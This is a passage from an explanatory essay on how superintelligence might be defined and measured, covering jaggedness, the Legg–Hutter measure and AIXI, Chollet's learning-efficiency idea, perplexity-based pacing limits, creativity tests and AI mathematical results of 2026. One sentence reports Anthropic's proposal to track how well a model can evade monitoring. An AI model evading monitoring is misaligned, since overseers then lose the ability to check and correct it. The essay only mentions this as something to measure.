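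Another problem is that the level scale has only two columns, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. More degrees would at least let us say roughly how far a system falls short of "virtually all".

### Jagged capability

"Virtually all" is especially hard to apply to AI systems because their abilities are jagged, meaning far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. For each task, the method subtracts the average human score from the model's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely they vary. The jaggedness index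 is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. It is zero if the result is the same for every task.

Their worked example uses two Google models from 2025 and only two tests, a mathematics exam and a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above average | 1.02 below average | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above average | 0.47 above average | 0.91 |

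The newer model was better at both tests and less jagged, because it improved most where it had been weak. Two tests are far too few to show a trend. The human groups also differ. Students have to qualify for the mathematics exam, so a score of 2 there is more impressive than a score of 2 on the puzzles.

The index can also hide unevenness in a superintelligent system's abilities, because the example caps scores at three standard deviations from the average to stop extreme scores from dominating. About one person in 740 reaches that level. A system at the cap on every task would look perfectly smooth, even if it were slightly better than a good student at one task and beyond all human ability at another.

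A few weaknesses can keep a system from finishing many projects. Suppose it is superhuman at 97% of tasks, which sounds like "virtually all", and incompetent at the rest. If a typical project involves twenty different tasks chosen at random, the chance that the system can do all twenty is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so it would get stuck on nearly half of its projects. The result is worse if the missing 3% includes something that most projects need, such as remembering last month's decisions. People also have uneven abilities, but they can usually get help from someone with different strengths, whereas a copy of the same model would have the same weaknesses.

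Whether this disqualifies the system depends partly on the judge's temperament. Coey (2026) observed in *On Jaggedness* that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this seems to go with their overall view of what AI can do. The level scale is closer to the second approach, because a system's general level is the minimum it reaches across most tasks, though it can still fail at some.

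Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to persist, but acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might be able to teach itself whatever it was bad at. If so, a superintelligence would not stay jagged for long, and a lasting weakness would be evidence that a system was not superintelligent.

### A frontier model of late 2026

A frontier model can be superintelligent or not even an AGI, depending on the standard.

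| Standard | In the model's best fields | Across virtually all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Median person | Far above | Above on most short tasks, below on some long ones |
| Best individual at each task | Above | Below |
| Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | Arguably above on some problems | Below |
| People can add nothing | Possibly passes on some problems | Fails |
| All of civilisation | Not applicable | Far below |

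The model does not clearly pass even the first standard, which may be surprising. Genewein and colleagues say that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI, with clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. A median office worker learns the habits of a new workplace in the first month and still knows them in the sixth, whereas a model whose weights no longer change has to rely on notes. The model passes if learning on the job counts as one task among thousands, but fails if it counts as part of nearly every job.

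In its best fields, the model is far ahead of any individual. The results Genewein and colleagues list include the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is over 35,000 lines a day, more than anyone could type. In another result, AI found and checked nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them.

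The best evidence that AI can outperform the expert groups comes from mathematics and computer science. In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, which researchers had relied on for more than two decades. The refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Researchers had not refuted the conjecture themselves, but most believed it and were not trying to, so nobody knows what 20,000 coordinated experts would have done in ten years. These successes are also in areas where a computer can check the answer, and they are weak evidence of AI's ability at diplomacy or bringing up children.

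### Whether there is a scale at all

Some critics think minds should not be ranked by comparison with humans. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people are specialists in what their ancestors needed to survive, and look general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. On this view, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess for a human but not objectively good, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) also denies that humans are general intelligences. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities into one score, and no set limit on the resources a system may use.

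Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the first argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real people have limited time and memory, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but a definition of superintelligence only requires a system to beat people at the things people care about, whether or not people are general. In chess, for example, Carlsen still sets the human record, even if his play is poor by computer standards.

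Psychologists have a better reason for believing in a single scale. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists describe with a general factor called *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to this work. But *g* describes how people differ from one another. A person who wins mathematics prizes can almost certainly plan a week's work, but AI systems with uneven abilities show that the same inference can fail for a machine. Saying that a machine has an IQ of 300 might therefore reveal little about what it could do.

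The strongest reply to the critics is that a ranking does not always need a single scale. If a system scores higher than every human on every task, it ranks first whatever weights we give the tasks. Weights matter only when there are exceptions. Suppose a system scores 100 at mathematics and 40 at planning, and a person scores 50 at both. The system has the higher average only if mathematics gets more than a sixth of the weight. So the critics' objection has little force against a definition that requires superiority at "all" tasks, but more against one that requires it at "virtually all".

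This objection is strongest against "much smarter", because even if a system wins at everything, there is no obvious way to measure its margin. Genewein and colleagues partly solve this by expressing the margin in experts and years, which can be counted. This works well for tasks that can be divided into parts, but 20,000 people writing a novel may do no better than the best of them, and the margin is then little more than finishing sooner.

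## Attempts to measure intelligence beyond the human range

Counting the margin in experts and years also cannot rank two systems that are both ahead of any human group. Some researchers have tried to avoid such problems with measures that do not start from human performance. The most general is a formula for the intelligence of any possible agent. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed the most practical one in November 2026, which is how well a language model predicts text.

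### The Legg–Hutter measure

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned Legg's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments into a measure that gives a single number.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a program, and an environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step the agent acts and gets back an observation and a numerical reward. In chess, the action is a move, the observation is the board after the opponent's reply, and the reward could be 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out from its observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter scaled the rewards so that the total in any environment is at most 1, which keeps an agent's expected total reward, V, between 0 and 1.

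To capture general ability, Legg and Hutter combined an agent's results in every computable environment, meaning any that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter gave more weight to the simpler ones. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. A game in which every turn is the same has a low K, because a few instructions describe it. A game that follows a list of a million coin flips has a K of about a million, because almost certainly no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it.

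For an agent π, the measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Suppose there were only three environments, two where the agent has two buttons to press and one where it plays chess. One agent is a chess program that presses buttons at random, and the other is a simple program that learns which actions are rewarded.

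| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's V | Learner's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left button always pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The paying button alternates | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| **Legg–Hutter score** | | | **0.079** | **0.138** |

The learner scores much higher even though it is terrible at chess. The measure thus requires breadth without anyone having to list the fields that matter. The rules of chess would actually take far more than ten bits. If they took a thousand, the weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, and perfect chess would make no visible difference to the score.

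This weighting makes the measure awkward for detecting superintelligence, because most of the weight is on environments with short descriptions, and people already do well in many of those. In 2011 a group that included the Spanish researcher José Hernández-Orallo gave a related test to people and to a simple learning algorithm, and the two scored about the same. A superintelligence could still score higher than people, because a task with a short description can be hard. For example, a very short program can multiply two huge prime numbers and reward the agent for recovering them from the product. But the size of the gap would be hard to interpret. The learner's score is 1.7 times the chess program's, and we can't tell from that ratio what either of them can do.

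### AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest score and named it AIXI. It begins by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it updates these probabilities, finds the plan with the highest expected reward across all the environments that are still possible, and takes the first action in that plan.

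Suppose AIXI had to consider only the two button environments above, and the alternating one rewards the left button first. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI initially assigns an 80% probability to the environment where the left button always gives a reward. It presses left and gets a reward, which fits both environments, so it presses left again. If it gets a second reward, it can rule out the alternating environment. If not, it can infer that the rewarded button alternates, and it makes no more mistakes. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it tries things out whenever the information is likely to be worth the reward it might give up.

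Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, explain that no agent can have a higher average score than AIXI when environments are weighted by simplicity. Other agents can still beat it in particular environments. A machine that can only press the right-hand button will do better wherever that button gives a reward, because AIXI must first learn that it does. Genewein and colleagues also note that AIXI is a method of learning, so comparing it with a trained language model is unfair unless AIXI gets the same training data. Even then, the language model might win on a particular benchmark, though AIXI would overtake it once the tests were broad enough.

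Nobody can build AIXI, because finding the shortest program that simulates an environment would mean running all the shorter candidates. Some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones. For the same reason, nobody can calculate an exact Legg–Hutter score. Researchers have built approximations that improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues taught a small version to play tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man. The same year, Legg and Veness estimated scores by testing agents on randomly generated programs in a tiny programming language. Random behaviour scored lowest and the small AIXI highest, as expected.

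Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), used this theory to describe superintelligence without reference to humans. AIXI has the highest theoretical score, and a machine is more intelligent the closer its score comes to AIXI's. The score does not depend on what the machine is made of.

This gives the scale a top, but it does not specify where "super" begins. Finding that point would require knowing roughly what a human would score, which is as impossible to calculate as a machine's score. Genewein and colleagues reply that intelligence is a continuum under this measure, so they only need the gap between AGI and ASI to be large. For something more concrete, though, they go back to the comparison with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. If two of the measure's inventors need a human comparison to say what they mean by ASI, the measure is probably better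 as a theory of what "more intelligent" means than as a way to recognise a superintelligence.

### Three objections to the measure

The most damaging objection is that K depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to write the programs. If a different machine had most of the rules of chess built in, chess might take only 2 bits and the button games 4 and 6. The chess program would then score 0.289 and the learner 0.094, reversing their order even though neither agent had changed.

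The usual defence is that any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter, a translating program of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by no more than a constant. That constant may be small relative to a K of a million, but K is an exponent in the formula, so a constant of only ten bits can change a weight about a thousandfold.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter, showed that for any agent a computer can run, however foolish, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. A badly chosen reference machine can also make AIXI behave absurdly. If the machine gives enough weight to a world where departing from a fixed routine ends all future reward, AIXI will stick to the routine and never discover that departing from it was safe. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely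 subjective.

Insisting on a simple, natural reference machine doesn't settle the choice, because nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest training a system on as much data as possible from interesting sources. This seems sensible, but people would decide which sources are interesting, which brings back some of the dependence on humans that the measure was supposed to remove.

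Another objection is that the measure ignores computing time. The environment waits for the agent to move, so a program that needs a century for each move scores the same as one that needs a second. This isn't a problem if, as Chalmers holds, speed is not part of intelligence. If speed does matter, the measure can include environments that continue without waiting for the agent. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior" addresses a different problem by giving less weight to environments that take a long time to simulate, which makes a version of AIXI computable in principle, though still impractical.

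Critics also object that the measure rewards success at tasks nobody cares about. Goldfeder and colleagues add that no real system could do well at all computable tasks. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning method is best for every problem, and argue that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. But the theorem in its usual form treats all problems as equally likely, whereas Legg and Hutter deliberately weight them unequally. With their weights, a finite number of environments accounts for nearly all of the score, so an agent could concentrate on those.

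The complaint about pointless tasks is harder to answer. Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI, so it would be safer to give those tasks less weight. Either way, somebody has to decide what interests people, and Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest" has the same problem.

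### Measuring how fast a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can increase a system's skill by giving it more practice or building in the necessary knowledge. He proposed measuring "skill-acquisition efficiency" instead. On this view, a system is more intelligent if it reaches a given level of skill with less built-in knowledge and less experience, especially at tasks unlike those it has practised.

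DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing about 44 million games against itself, nearly 900 times as many as a grandmaster who has played 50,000. AlphaZero plays much better than the grandmaster, but by Chollet's standard she is probably more intelligent, at least at chess. The comparison is not exact, because evolution gave her eyesight and a sense of space, which Chollet would count as built-in knowledge.

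Chollet created a set of puzzles called ARC to test for this kind of efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few examples in which one coloured grid turns into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Practice is meant to help very little, because every puzzle has a new rule.

A system could be superhuman by Chollet's measure if it learned practically everything from much less experience than people need. But some tasks leave little room to improve on human learning. If a person can solve a puzzle after seeing two examples, and one example is not enough to identify the rule, no superintelligence can solve it with fewer than two. There is more room to improve in tasks such as chess or medicine, which take people years to learn. AIXI's prediction method sets the theoretical limit, because on average no method makes fewer mistakes while it learns.

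In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues described a similar idea, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such an intelligence can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how fast an agent acquires new skills. They consider this more practical than testing performance because the list of possible skills is endless, but anyone can time how long a system takes to learn a new one.

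Chollet wanted to compare machines specifically with human intelligence, although he accepted that people are "general" only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues reject human baselines except as a reference point in early development. They argue that systems which practise against themselves can surpass people without imitating them, and that human-level tests keep attention on human tasks. But their own definition includes the phrase "exceed humans", so somebody still has to find out how well humans do a task before declaring that a system has adapted well enough to exceed them.

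Whether a measure counts time or experience also affects the result. A program moved to a computer twice as fast may learn in half the time from the same number of examples. Goldfeder and colleagues, who count time, would then consider it more intelligent, but Chollet, who counts experience, would not. Learning a single skill is easy to time, but an overall figure requires deciding how much each skill counts, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. They would also accept a collection of specialists in place of one system that does everything, because they doubt that the AI best at folding proteins will also be best at folding laundry.

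Measures of learning and measures of performance can give opposite results for the same system. Suppose a new system knows no medicine but could learn in an afternoon to be a better surgeon than any human. It is superhuman by the standard of Goldfeder and colleagues, but arguably would not meet Bostrom's definition until it had done that learning. A frontier model of late 2026, by contrast, knows more medicine than any doctor but learns poorly on the job.

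### Perplexity

Unlike these measures, perplexity gives developers a number they can use to score their next model. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave to the words that actually came next.

For example, two models might give these probabilities to the words of "the dog buried it":

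| Actual word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| dog | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| buried | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| it | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **Bits in total** | **8** | **5** |
| **Bits per word** | **2** | **1.25** |
| **Perplexity** | **4** | **2.4** |

A probability of 1/2 corresponds to one bit, 1/4 to two and 1/8 to three. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average number of bits. Model A's perplexity is 4, which means its average uncertainty equals that of a choice between four equally likely words. Model B has a lower perplexity, so it predicts the sentence better. The number of bits also shows how far each model could compress the sentence, because better prediction leaves less information to store. Researchers usually report the average itself, called log-perplexity or loss, often using natural logarithms instead of bits.

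Perplexity has a theoretical link to AIXI, which combines a perfect predictor with a perfect planner. Genewein and colleagues write that training a huge model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's predictor. When researchers compared about thirty public models in 2024, the models that compressed text better also scored higher on benchmarks, in a nearly linear relationship. These are good reasons to expect perplexity to track something important, although it does not measure planning directly.

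### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. On 22 November, he published the company's internal measurements for the first time. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At around 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

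Pachocki wanted AI companies to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Eight days later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" and pointed to perplexity as a standard. The limits would rise as safeguards improved, which Downes (2026) called a fancy way of saying there were no limits.

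Perplexity, which measures how well a system predicts the next word, is a flawed measure of how far AI exceeds people because people are bad at it. A 2022 comparison found that even small language models, which could barely write a coherent page, predicted the next word better than humans did. If superintelligence meant beating humans at perplexity by a wide margin, it would have arrived before ChatGPT. Estimates of human perplexity are also unreliable. One published figure, 12, was extrapolated from people's ratings of whether sentences looked human, not from their actual predictions.

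Someone could still rank models by perplexity and look separately at what each one can do, but perplexity doesn't show in advance what those abilities will be. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model that started making mathematical breakthroughs, a drop that sounds small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Perplexity also has a minimum that no model can beat, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows what that minimum is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself listed this as a challenge.

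### Anthropic's figures and objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns to solve problems by trying and getting rewarded.

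To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared loss with a capability score that Anthropic uses internally. The score is apparently modelled on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Two Chinese accounts of his post report the figures for OpenAI's models. The capability scores are in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and the losses are from 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*

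| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Similarly, between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 130 to 140 while the loss hardly changed.

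An independent analysis suggests that this gap is large but not total. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used each model's perplexity and release date to predict its Epoch score. Among models with equal perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So roughly half of the improvement came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov was unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

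Kaplan also objected that companies could stay within a limit by making their loss look worse without making a model less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. If it assigns a probability of zero to "zebra" and the word appears, its perplexity is infinite, but the model might still be outstanding at science. Auditors would notice that trick but would probably miss some subtler ones.

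Even honest companies would find it hard to compare their results. Models predict tokens, which can be parts of words, and each company divides text into tokens in its own way. In the example above, Model A needed 8 bits for four words. If its developers split the same sentence into eight tokens and it still needed 8 bits, that would be one bit per token, and its perplexity would fall from 4 to 2 without any improvement in prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic also test on different data, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of their curves are comparable as a result. Both problems seem fixable. Ivanov corrected for differences in tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared set of test data.

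Kaplan also worried that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. He proposed tracking three things alongside loss: how capable a model is when training is complete, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Only the research speed-up directly measures a margin over unaided people, and it covers a single field.

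One advantage of perplexity over a capability score is that models do not max it out. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A score that combines benchmarks constantly needs harder ones, and beyond the human range it may be difficult to find anyone who can write them.

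### Creativity and wisdom

Bostrom's 1998 definition included creativity and wisdom, but none of these measures scores either separately. In the Legg–Hutter measure, creativity counts only when it leads to more reward. An agent that invents a strange new chess opening gets credit if the opening wins games, but not for originality alone. Part of wisdom counts in the same way, because an agent has to give up small rewards now for larger ones later. But the environment fixes the reward, so an agent gets no credit for realising that the goal is not worth pursuing, which many people would consider the most important part of wisdom.

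Chollet's puzzles require some inventiveness, since the solver must think of a rule it has not seen before in each one. His measure fits wisdom badly because it gives less credit for a skill the more experience it took to acquire, and people often acquire good judgement through decades of experience. A system that needed long experience to become wise would score poorly, however wise it became. Goldfeder and colleagues count creativity and wisdom if they are useful skills that a system can learn, but they leave others to decide what is useful, and deciding that well would require some wisdom.

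Perplexity measures neither originality nor good judgment. A model has to know a good deal about poetry to predict the next line of a poem, but few readers would guess an original line, so the best lines tend to raise the model's perplexity. A model predicting an advice column also gets the same credit for anticipating a foolish answer as a sensible one, whether or not it can tell them apart.

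## What counts as surpassing human creativity

Bostrom's 1998 definition requires a superintelligence to be much better than the best human brains at "scientific creativity", but he did not explain how to tell whether a system meets this standard. The standard is high, because few scientists ever have an idea that changes their field. A system could be more inventive than 99% of them and still fall well short of Darwin. In a 2009 essay, Bostrom counted creativity as part of intelligence and wrote that a superintelligence would "by definition" be "much better at inventing than we are". But inventions include both calculus and kitchen tools, and a system that was superhuman at designing kitchen tools might be no help with mathematics.

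### Boden's distinctions

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gave the best-known account of these differences in *The Creative Mind* (1990). She called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, and she separated two meanings of "new". An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. As a young man in India with few books, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan worked out many results that Europeans had already published. Rediscovering them probably took as much ability as discovering them had, but it added nothing to mathematics.

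Boden also described three ways of reaching a new idea:

- Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a tiny solar system.
- Exploration looks for new possibilities within an existing set of rules, which Boden called a conceptual space. A player who finds a new chess opening is exploring.
- Transformation changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that made no sense before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found new geometries.

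In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light along two perpendicular paths, hoping to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. They did not find the effect they expected. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's special relativity did without the ether. Both could explain the result, but Lorentz was exploring the existing theory while Einstein transformed it.

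Definitions of superintelligence differ in which kinds of creativity they require.

| Definition | New to whom | What the system must manage |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | History | All three kinds, since the best scientists have transformed their fields |
| Good, 1965 | History | All three in principle, though an intelligence explosion needs only enough to design better machines |
| Genewein and colleagues | History | More than a large research field achieves in ten years, which is mostly combination and exploration |
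| Level 5 of Morris and colleagues | Depends on the tasks | Depends on the tasks |
| Legg–Hutter measure | The agent | Whatever earns reward |

Being the first in history to have an idea is partly luck, because it depends on what everyone else has done. Psychological creativity, which means having ideas that are new to oneself, is a better sign of ability and is easier to test because everybody can attempt the same task. With a language model, however, it is hard to show that an idea is new even to the model, because its training data may have included it.

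### Tests of divergent thinking

Most experiments that compare the creativity of people and models test divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many varied ideas. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) uses two standard tasks. In the Alternative Uses Task, participants list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a rope. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. A program then represents each word as a point in a space of meanings, where "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "algebra". The score is usually the average distance across the 21 pairs that seven of the words can form, so less related words score higher.

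Language models passed the average person on the word task early. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 beat 96% of people. Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues published the largest comparison in 2026, testing several models against about 100,000 people. GPT-4 beat the human average, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model, and the top tenth scored higher still. People also kept an advantage in writing haiku, film synopses and very short stories.

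The two results for GPT-4 are hard to reconcile. On a bell curve, the average of the top half falls at about the 79th percentile, so a model at the 96th should be well above it. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) describes the findings in this area as contradictory, probably because researchers use different methods. That study compared models separately with more creative and less creative people, which is a better design for anyone interested in superintelligence.

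A model's ideas can be better than people's on average without including the best idea. Suppose judges mark ideas out of 100. People's ideas average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a model's average 55 with a standard deviation of 4. About 1,350 out of a million human ideas would score above 80, but a million ideas from the model would almost certainly include none. In a similar result from 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots to list uses for everyday objects. The chatbots did better on average, partly because people gave more poor answers, but the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. Science depends heavily on the best ideas, since researchers can discard the bad ones.

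Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and it would not be surprising if one outscored every person on the word task, but that would be weak evidence that it had surpassed human creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) compared models with two programs that have no creativity. One picks random words from a dictionary database, and the other is designed to exploit the scoring method. This exploit is possible because the task measures only novelty, whereas Boden's definition also requires value. Among people, divergent thinking tends to go with creative achievement in real life, but a machine could easily have one without the other.

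### Research ideas, before and after the experiment

Asking experts to judge research proposals is closer to testing scientific creativity. Chenglei Si and colleagues did this in 2024 with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Forty-nine of them wrote proposals, and a language model wrote others on the same topics. The model generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, and software removed the duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Experts who did not know which proposals humans had written rated the model's ideas more novel, at about 5.6 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.8 for the human ideas.

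However, the experts were not offering their best work. Most came up with their proposals just for the study, and on average they ranked these proposals only slightly above the middle of their own past ideas. Only about 200 of every 4,000 rough ideas the model generated were distinct.

A further problem is that anyone judging a proposal has to guess whether it will work. For a second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 experts to carry out proposals assigned at random, some human and some from the model. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average change in score between the proposal and the finished work:

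| Score | Model's ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The model's ideas lost their lead in effectiveness once the projects were finished. Their score fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the score for the human ideas barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the experimental results, which showed that the model's ideas had sounded better than they were. The human ideas' final lead was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that they were better.

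Both studies used a model from 2024 and rated ideas one at a time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the range of ideas that models produce with the range in human papers. This is more informative if a model's ideas are individually good but rather alike. Using models as judges would be much cheaper than recruiting experts, but the same paper cites evidence that reviews written by models focus on technical validity and give too little weight to novelty.

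### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

AI has since produced many results that are new to history. In early October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems in mathematics, as Lance Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The AI solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, so it presumably attempted more than 3,700. Few human mathematicians solve even one problem of this kind in a career. But people posed the problems, and deciding what is worth asking is a large part of scientific creativity.

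The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, later the same month, is a good case for looking at the method. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) explains the underlying problem using on/off switches. There are *n* switches and a list of rules, each involving at most three switches, such as "switch 4 is off or switch 7 is on". The task is to count the settings that obey every rule. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis that any algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number *c* above zero.

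OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, ignoring constants. The fraction multiplying *n* in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* works. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, the fraction would be 0.66 for 2^100 switches and 0.13 for 2^10,000.

Anthropic had its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) describes the central step, which turns the counting problem into an algebraic one called a clique sum. A clique sum involves a set of dots with a line between every pair. Each line carries a string of bits, and each dot has a table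 that gives a number for every combination of strings on its lines. The aim is to multiply all the dots' numbers together for each possible choice of strings, then add up the products. The algorithm works in levels, each of which squares the number of dots and cuts the computation needed per bit by a constant factor. With enough levels, the total falls below the hypothesis's lower bound.

Much of the material for this discovery came from people. Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, including work on networks of tables joined in much this way. In one 2024 reference, Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski proved that a conjecture about fast calculation with such tables and a conjecture about the hardness of another problem cannot both be true. So people already suspected that this area of algebra might threaten beliefs about which problems are hard. The list also has three works on octonions,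 an eight-dimensional number system that few people would connect with switches. The references suggest that Claude combined existing fields and then explored further than anyone had, though they don't prove which ideas it started from, because Anthropic's researchers worked with it on the paper after the discovery.

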